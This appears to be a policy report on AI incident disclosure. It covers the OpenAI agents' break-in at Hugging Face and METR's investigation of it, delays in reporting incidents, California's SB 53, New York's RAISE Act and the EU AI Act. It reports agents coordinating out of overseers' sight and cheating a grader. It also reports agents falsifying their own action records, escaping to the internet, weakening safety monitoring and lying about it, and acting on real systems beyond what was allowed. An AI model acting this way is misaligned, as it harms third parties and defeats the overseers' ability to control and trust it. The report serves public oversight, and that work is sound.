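On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report and the basis for the redactions.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland repeated that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. She also conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

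The concession is useful to the committee because Anthropic now accepts both that the findings matter and that outsiders can't properly check them. Byrne (2026) used it the same day in a letter under the same title, which asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

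Most of Anthropic's stated objection does not apply to Byrne's second request. A committee of MPs does not train AI models, so it could not use the information to develop them faster. The remaining worry is a leak, and Anthropic already accepted some risk of one by showing the material to METR. It could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report under supervision without keeping copies.

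The committee would also need a technical adviser with enough expertise to disagree with METR. METR's specialists spent eleven weeks on the evidence and could question the people who had produced it, but still found much of it ambiguous. An MP who spent an afternoon reading an unredacted copy could confirm that the evidence exists and see whether the redactions look excessive, but would struggle to say whether 80% is the right figure.

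On 5 December, Byrne's deadline was six days away. His letter is a request and cites no power to compel Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants legislators to go further and has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

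## The Hugging Face break-in: how incidents inside a company become public

Anthropic could refuse the Commons committee because it controlled the evidence. A company has less control when its models break into someone else's computers, because the victim also has evidence. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that can run programs and take many steps on their own) when they broke in. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

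### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face caught them with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

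OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI set out this sequence in a technical report on 26 August.

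OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had taken three days to announce the break-in. Nearly all of OpenAI's delay came from not noticing its connection to the break-in. Once it made the connection, it took a day to admit responsibility. The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems had triggered it. If Hugging Face had been worse at detecting intruders, the break-in might have stayed unknown for much longer.

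The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

### How the account changed in five weeks

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". "Pre-release" suggested that the second model was a coming product. A week later, OpenAI explained that it was an internal research prototype, which the company had since shut down and secured. Outsiders learned that a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol existed, and what it could do with reduced safeguards, because of an accident. OpenAI would probably never have described the prototype in a system card. The company also disclosed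 that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI wrote in the same first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This accurately described the 19 July alert, but readers could not tell that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI and Hugging Face released more details in stages. On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. On 29 July Hugging Face published its own report, which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026). On 5 August OpenAI staff said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Fortune (2026) reported from the talk that OpenAI had also had an internal security incident on 4 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said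 it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The technical report of 26 August contained the most damaging facts. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity disabled a shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

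OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The public learned of the May sighting three months later and of the June alert two months later. Learning of these near misses in June would have helped Hugging Face more than any of the reports it got in August.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company had given the agents. The report was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems.

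### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

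The investigation corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had written that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. This is more worrying than stealing solutions, because hundreds of agents were working together to deceive whatever was checking them. Some practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts.

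METR wrote in May that agents inside AI companies could probably start a small rogue operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. The break-in is consistent with that, because OpenAI was not actively investigating, but it shows how much the reassurance depended on a company doing so.

OpenAI first picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion and gave them to METR. METR complained that the material was incomplete, so OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The team also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own staff.

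The limits were considerable:

- OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded.
- METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for most of what happened in May and June, including the warnings it missed.
- The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. It caught errors and could not rule out that the model had lied.
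- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty word for word.

METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but readers should expect a gentler tone than they would get from an investigator who did not depend on companies for invitations.

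On 28 July, before its work at OpenAI began, METR described what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Searching the training data would help most in explaining how the models came to behave this way, a question that OpenAI kept out of scope.

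### Other incidents and their delays

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

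Anthropic has also disclosed incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and, in October, made it public along with several other unintended actions.

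Other companies have had trouble similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both revealed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations.

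On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

| Incident | When it happened | First known outside the company | First source | Notice to those affected or to an authority | Delay |
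|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed by itself and told law enforcement; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | 3 days, then 8 days for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI agents use a message board | From 12 May | 5 August | OpenAI's conference talk | The board was on OpenAI's own systems | 12 weeks |
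| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | September | Notice to the Australian government | Government told in September | 2 to 4 months |
| OpenAI models upload a user's material to public sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | 16 September | OpenAI | The models did not ask the user | About 11 months for the first upload |
| Claude files visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic | Anthropic told the US government | 4 to 6 months for the first, 1 to 3 for the last |
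| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | Recent when published | 20 October | OpenAI | The monitoring was OpenAI's own | No exact figure |

The one incident that a victim announced had the shortest calculable delay. When the developer was the first source, outsiders usually waited months. The Medicare case is the most serious of these cases because, for at least two months, the government did not know to check its own portal for damage.

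A company may disclose an incident long after it happened because it discovered it late, not because it was hiding it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went back through records of millions of past runs, and it may have discovered some incidents only then. To tell the difference, readers would need to know when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told someone. Companies often give only the first and last of these dates.

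### Nineteen cases or thousands of incidents

The upload in the table comes from a series of cases that OpenAI began publishing on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the first six. In one, an unreleased model from OpenAI's Astra family wrote instructions to ignore the developer's messages into its own working summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures.

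Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether it is ready to disclose. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

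The six-day promise covers only the last part of the delay before an incident becomes public, so the series could include an upload from 11 months earlier. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six cases as behaviour observed in the last six months. An upload in October 2025 fits that description only if OpenAI noticed it long afterwards.

By 16 October, OpenAI's series had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). But Axios had reported thousands of security incidents in September. Both numbers can be right because they count different things. A security team may log every alert or blocked attempt, while OpenAI's series consists of cases that staff flagged and reviewers chose to publish, and one case can cover many events. The Hugging Face break-in could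 count as one incident, 700 (one per agent that took part) or more than 17,000 (one per action in Hugging Face's log). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately found 19 instances of models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempting attacks, but the match with OpenAI's 19 cases is a coincidence.

Neither number is a rate. Calculating one would require dividing the incidents by the number of chances the agents had to misbehave, such as runs or hours of work, and companies seldom publish that figure. METR's report allows a rough estimate for one experiment. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If the total was between 20,000 and 70,000, the share was between 1% and 4%. That share is a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI found that models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this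 test when it adds the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

Published counts can also rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose company A has 100 incidents, notices 20 and publishes 10, while company B has 20 incidents, notices 18 and publishes all 18. B appears to have almost twice as many incidents as A, though it has a fifth as many.

### Training pauses and new reviews

OpenAI also had to explain what it was doing to prevent another break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The quoted wording excludes models that OpenAI does not intend to release, such as the one that led the attack, but the company had separately stopped all work with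 that model on 25 July.

The public also learned from the post that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The post came out 11 days after that decision, much sooner than a system card at release would have.

OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had focused on staff use and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every test in which models could use tools. Under the new rules, its system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much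 computing as the activity being monitored.

The new rules did not prevent another escape. Stan (2026) reported on 26 September, in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, that an agent had got onto the internet from a training environment that month and run for two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

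OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, collected these measures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

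The review before staff use is the biggest improvement, because it comes before the stage that outsiders know least about. The 35-second limit is less impressive than it sounds, because it only applies once someone orders a halt. In July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Outsiders also can't confirm from a company's post that a pause took place or that a review was strict. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could check both fairly easily.

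### Why report, and why companies hesitate

Voluntary reports can cover only what a company has noticed, and they depend on its definitions. OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment and when a case is ready to report, and it can delay details for security or legal reasons. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already require reports. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

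Disclosing incidents can also damage a company's reputation. OpenAI's series produced headlines about rogue agents, and a competitor that published nothing would have looked safer that autumn, whatever was happening inside it. GovAI suggests trying a safe harbour that would give some protection to companies that report early and honestly. It also wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. A safe harbour seems worth trying if it protects only prompt reports. Otherwise a company could wait until a journalist called and still claim protection.

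After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design the reporting process. Hoefer also notes that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Incomplete reports are still useful because readers can act on a single case without knowing how common it is. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead, and it advised other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it. Other AI developers can search their own logs for message boards like the one at OpenAI, and METR notes that agents from other companies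 have already built some.

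## California and New York: reports on internal use that go to the state

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large AI companies to send the state summaries of the risks from models their staff use, including models they never release. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can't opt out of these laws as they can a review by METR. However, California keeps the summaries secret, and both laws largely let companies decide what the summaries contain. SB 53 also covers the reporting of AI incidents. It was already law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials decided that the break-in fell below its threshold.

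### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local recounts. In June 2025, a working group that Newsom had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any particular bill and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding transparency requirements to SB 53 on the group's advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

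*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state lets companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise. The companies disclose the evidence for those safeguards, and government bodies check what they say. Lawmakers can later use the evidence to write better rules.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies much more on trust than on verification. Companies send their summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't give that office power to demand the full assessments or to test models. The office must review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't have to review these summaries. The law doesn't require companies to hire outside assessors, only to describe how they use them.

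### What companies have to publish

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions don't depend on release, so SB 53 partly closes the gap that Kwon and Casper found in rules that apply only once a product enters the market.

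A large developer has to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

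Several parts of the framework apply to unreleased models. The company must describe how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Readers learn the company's general rules, but nothing about any particular model.

By the time a company deploys a new model, it must issue a transparency report giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that covers these points meets the requirement.

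The timing therefore depends on what "deploy" means. The California Legislature defined it as letting someone outside the company use, alter or copy a model or build it into other software, and excluded access given mainly for development or evaluation. Staff use doesn't trigger a report, and neither does lending a model to METR for testing, but a limited release probably does. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners so that they could find flaws in important software, which looks like use rather than evaluation. If so, California law required at least a short public report on the model, though Anthropic's own policy was unclear on this point. Anthropic published a 245-page system card, which went far beyond that minimum.

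### The confidential summaries

SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. The law doesn't require the office to approve that schedule.

The word "any" also gives developers a lot of discretion. The law doesn't require a separate assessment for each internal model or list what an assessment must cover. A California State Assembly committee analysis similarly noted that, in their published documents, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

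SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter outright lies. It does less to deter statements that are accurate but vague, such as Anthropic's claim that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The office may show the summaries only to staff who need to know about them, and they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them by request. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. It contains no such permission for the summaries of internal risk, so it isn't clear that even legislators would see them.

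### What counts as an incident

SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

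A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Anyone filling out the reporting form must state whether the incident involved internal use. The law separately protects certain employees who report risks.

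Only the deception category can cover an incident in which nobody is hurt. If someone stole the weights of a company's best unreleased model and nobody got hurt, the company would not have to report it. This is a serious omission, because METR identified theft as one of the main dangers for models still inside a company, and officials would want to know about a theft before anyone used the stolen copy.

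At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the break-in didn't fit the three categories that require harm, and it was doubtful that it met the conditions of the fourth, which covers deception. METR published its evidence of deception by the agents 16 days after the hearing, and that evidence strengthens the case for the fourth category. But someone would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't explain. In September a spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

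The cases OpenAI described in October, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring and one agent then falsely denied doing so, seem closer to the fourth category. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported them to California, because incident reports are also exempt from public records requests.

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due dates and has a space for a link to each report. If the first report is nearly empty, the high threshold may be the reason, so it would not show that little went wrong. There is no equivalent yearly report on internal use.

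The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to file a summary, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the biggest developers, so the lawsuit itself would probably worry them more than the fine.

### New York's faster deadline

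New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The version published by the New York State Senate replaces the original article with one whose statement of purpose closely follows California's.

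The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts and finds that their rules on internal use are substantially the same. New York therefore gets its own reports on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

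The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter in New York than in California, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Penalties are higher for repeat violations, according to a summary of the New York bill by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force in 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
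| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | The same |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write detailed rules | Narrow | Broad |

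New York's power to write rules may matter most for unreleased models, because its office could define what a report on internal use has to contain. California's SB 53 mentions regulations by the Office of Emergency Services only for accepting federal incident rules in place of the state's own. New York also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay towards its office's costs, so the office should have some money for staff who can understand what they receive.

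### A model that staff start using on 10 January

Suppose a large developer lets its staff start using a new model on 10 January 2027 and files its California summaries at the end of each quarter. On 20 February it discovers that the model has deceived its monitors seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident.

| Date | What California receives | What the public sees if the model is never released | What the public sees if release is on 1 June |
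|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Nothing | The company's general framework | The same framework |
| By 7 March | An incident report | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | A summary, which covers the model if the company has assessed it | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 June | Nothing extra if there is no release | Nothing | A transparency report |
| 30 June | The next summary | Nothing | Nothing further |
| 1 January 2028 | The office's own yearly report is due | The incident, as part of anonymous totals | The same totals |

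New York would require a report of the incident by about 23 February. In California, the first summary that could mention the model arrives 80 days after staff start using it. If the company had chosen to report every six months, the wait would be 171 days. SB 53 does not specify whether six months is "reasonable".

If the model never leaves the company, the public doesn't learn from these filings that it exists. Even the yearly report on incidents wouldn't name the company or the model.

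The company first has to publish information about the model at its release on 1 June, 142 days after staff began using it. The only date its transparency report must include is the release date. The company doesn't have to disclose when internal use began or that the February incident happened, except where these details are part of the risk assessments it summarises. Readers could therefore easily assume the model was new. The company would keep sending summaries to the state after release, because its duty to report on internal use continues.

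If the company gave the model to a few business partners on 1 March for their own work, the transparency report would be due then, three months before the general release.

### What a useful report would contain

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide in April 2026 to cover what the laws leave unspecified. They want a company to argue, with evidence, that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The company would separately address harm the model might do on its own initiative and harm an employee might do with it. For each, it would cover means (whether the model or the employee could cause serious harm), motive (whether they would want to) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them).

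For a misbehaving model, the proposed evidence includes:

- **Means:** the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete, and how well it can hide its reasoning.
- **Motive:** its behaviour in tests where it seems to be unwatched, and any worrying behaviour during real use, even if minor.
- **Opportunity:** how much of its code goes into production without human review, and how often monitors catch known bad behaviour or raise false alarms.

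Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm to fail first, because models keep improving. In October, METR relied mainly on an argument of this kind when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

Under the guide, companies should also present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. Details of how a company vets employees and watches for insider misuse would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a disloyal employee could use them to avoid detection. The rest would be better suited to a public summary, redacted where necessary.

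A company would file a report every quarter, and also within 14 days of any change that seriously undermined its earlier safety argument. In the example, if the new model was much more capable than the last one, California would learn about it by around 24 January rather than 31 March. The company would probably have to file another report after the February incident.

The test for which systems need a report is weaker. A system needs one if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes bad goals harder to rule out. Giving a system wider access inside the company isn't one of these reasons, although Delaney and colleagues include such access in their definition of internal use. A company could therefore give a released model control over its training code and argue that no new report was due. Charnock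 and colleagues avoid this problem because they define internally deployed models by the privileged work they do.

### Is anyone complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because the summaries are confidential, there is no public record of who has filed one. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but Mission Local's September account of the law mentions no fine.

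Outsiders can more easily check whether companies comply with the parts of the law that they have to fulfil in public. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the promise was part of OpenAI's framework and the accusation is correct, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The Midas Project could make its case by comparing a public promise with what OpenAI had published, but nobody outside the state government can check whether a summary sent to the state is missing or empty.

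The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing these documents might endanger people or hinder the response to an incident. That is a good reason to protect descriptions of monitoring systems and unpatched weaknesses. Companies may also be more candid in private, as Anthropic was in the confidential version of its August risk report.

The objection to secret summaries is that they inform only a few officials, who may lack the time or expertise to challenge them. A contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge. But that knowledge doesn't help the public prepare for stronger models or judge whether the office is doing its job.

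The exemption is also broader than the reason for it. SB 53 already lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Legislature could apply the same rule to the summaries. Some of what remained would be bland, but readers would learn that a model exists and what it does inside the company. If that goes too far for companies with unannounced products, the state could at least publish which companies have filed and for what period. That would answer Bauer-Kahan's question without revealing anything about a model.

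### Proposed amendments and federal preemption

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state has since passed two laws on auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of AI auditors starting in 2029.

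On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that the state go much further by setting baseline safety standards and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and disclose more about AI that automates AI research. Outsiders would learn the most about unreleased models from independent testing during development, because someone other than the company would examine the models before release.

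Turning these recommendations into law will take time. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to build on SB 53, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed it in *RTFB*, subject to technical fixes. California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so AB 1 may not apply until 2028.

Congress could also override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, but courts would probably have to decide whether a duty to report on internal use counts as regulating development. Meanwhile, more states are adopting the approach. AEI's *Regulating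 the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

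## The EU Code of Practice and models never placed on the market

The European Union's officials can demand documents, run their own evaluations and impose large fines, while California's officials wait for companies to send them summaries and have no power to test a model. But most of the EU's duties on AI models begin when a company places a model on the market, and it is still an open legal question whether a model used only by its developer's staff ever counts as placed on the market.

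The duties come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

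### When a model counts as placed on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Selling access through an app and offering the weights for download both clearly qualify. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against counting models that stay inside the company as placed on the market.

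The case against covering these models starts with the Act's wording. The Act applies to companies that put AI *systems* into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the Act, also rules out duties for a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

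The case for covering internally used models relies on another sentence in the same recital, under which a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. To write code or run experiments, a model needs software, tools and permissions, and the combination is a system. A company that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent has therefore arguably placed the underlying model on the market. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "market" to include any business use, which would erase most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". He also points out that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover narrow internal systems but not the most capable ones.

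The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a middle position. They list internal use as an example of placing on the market, but only if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

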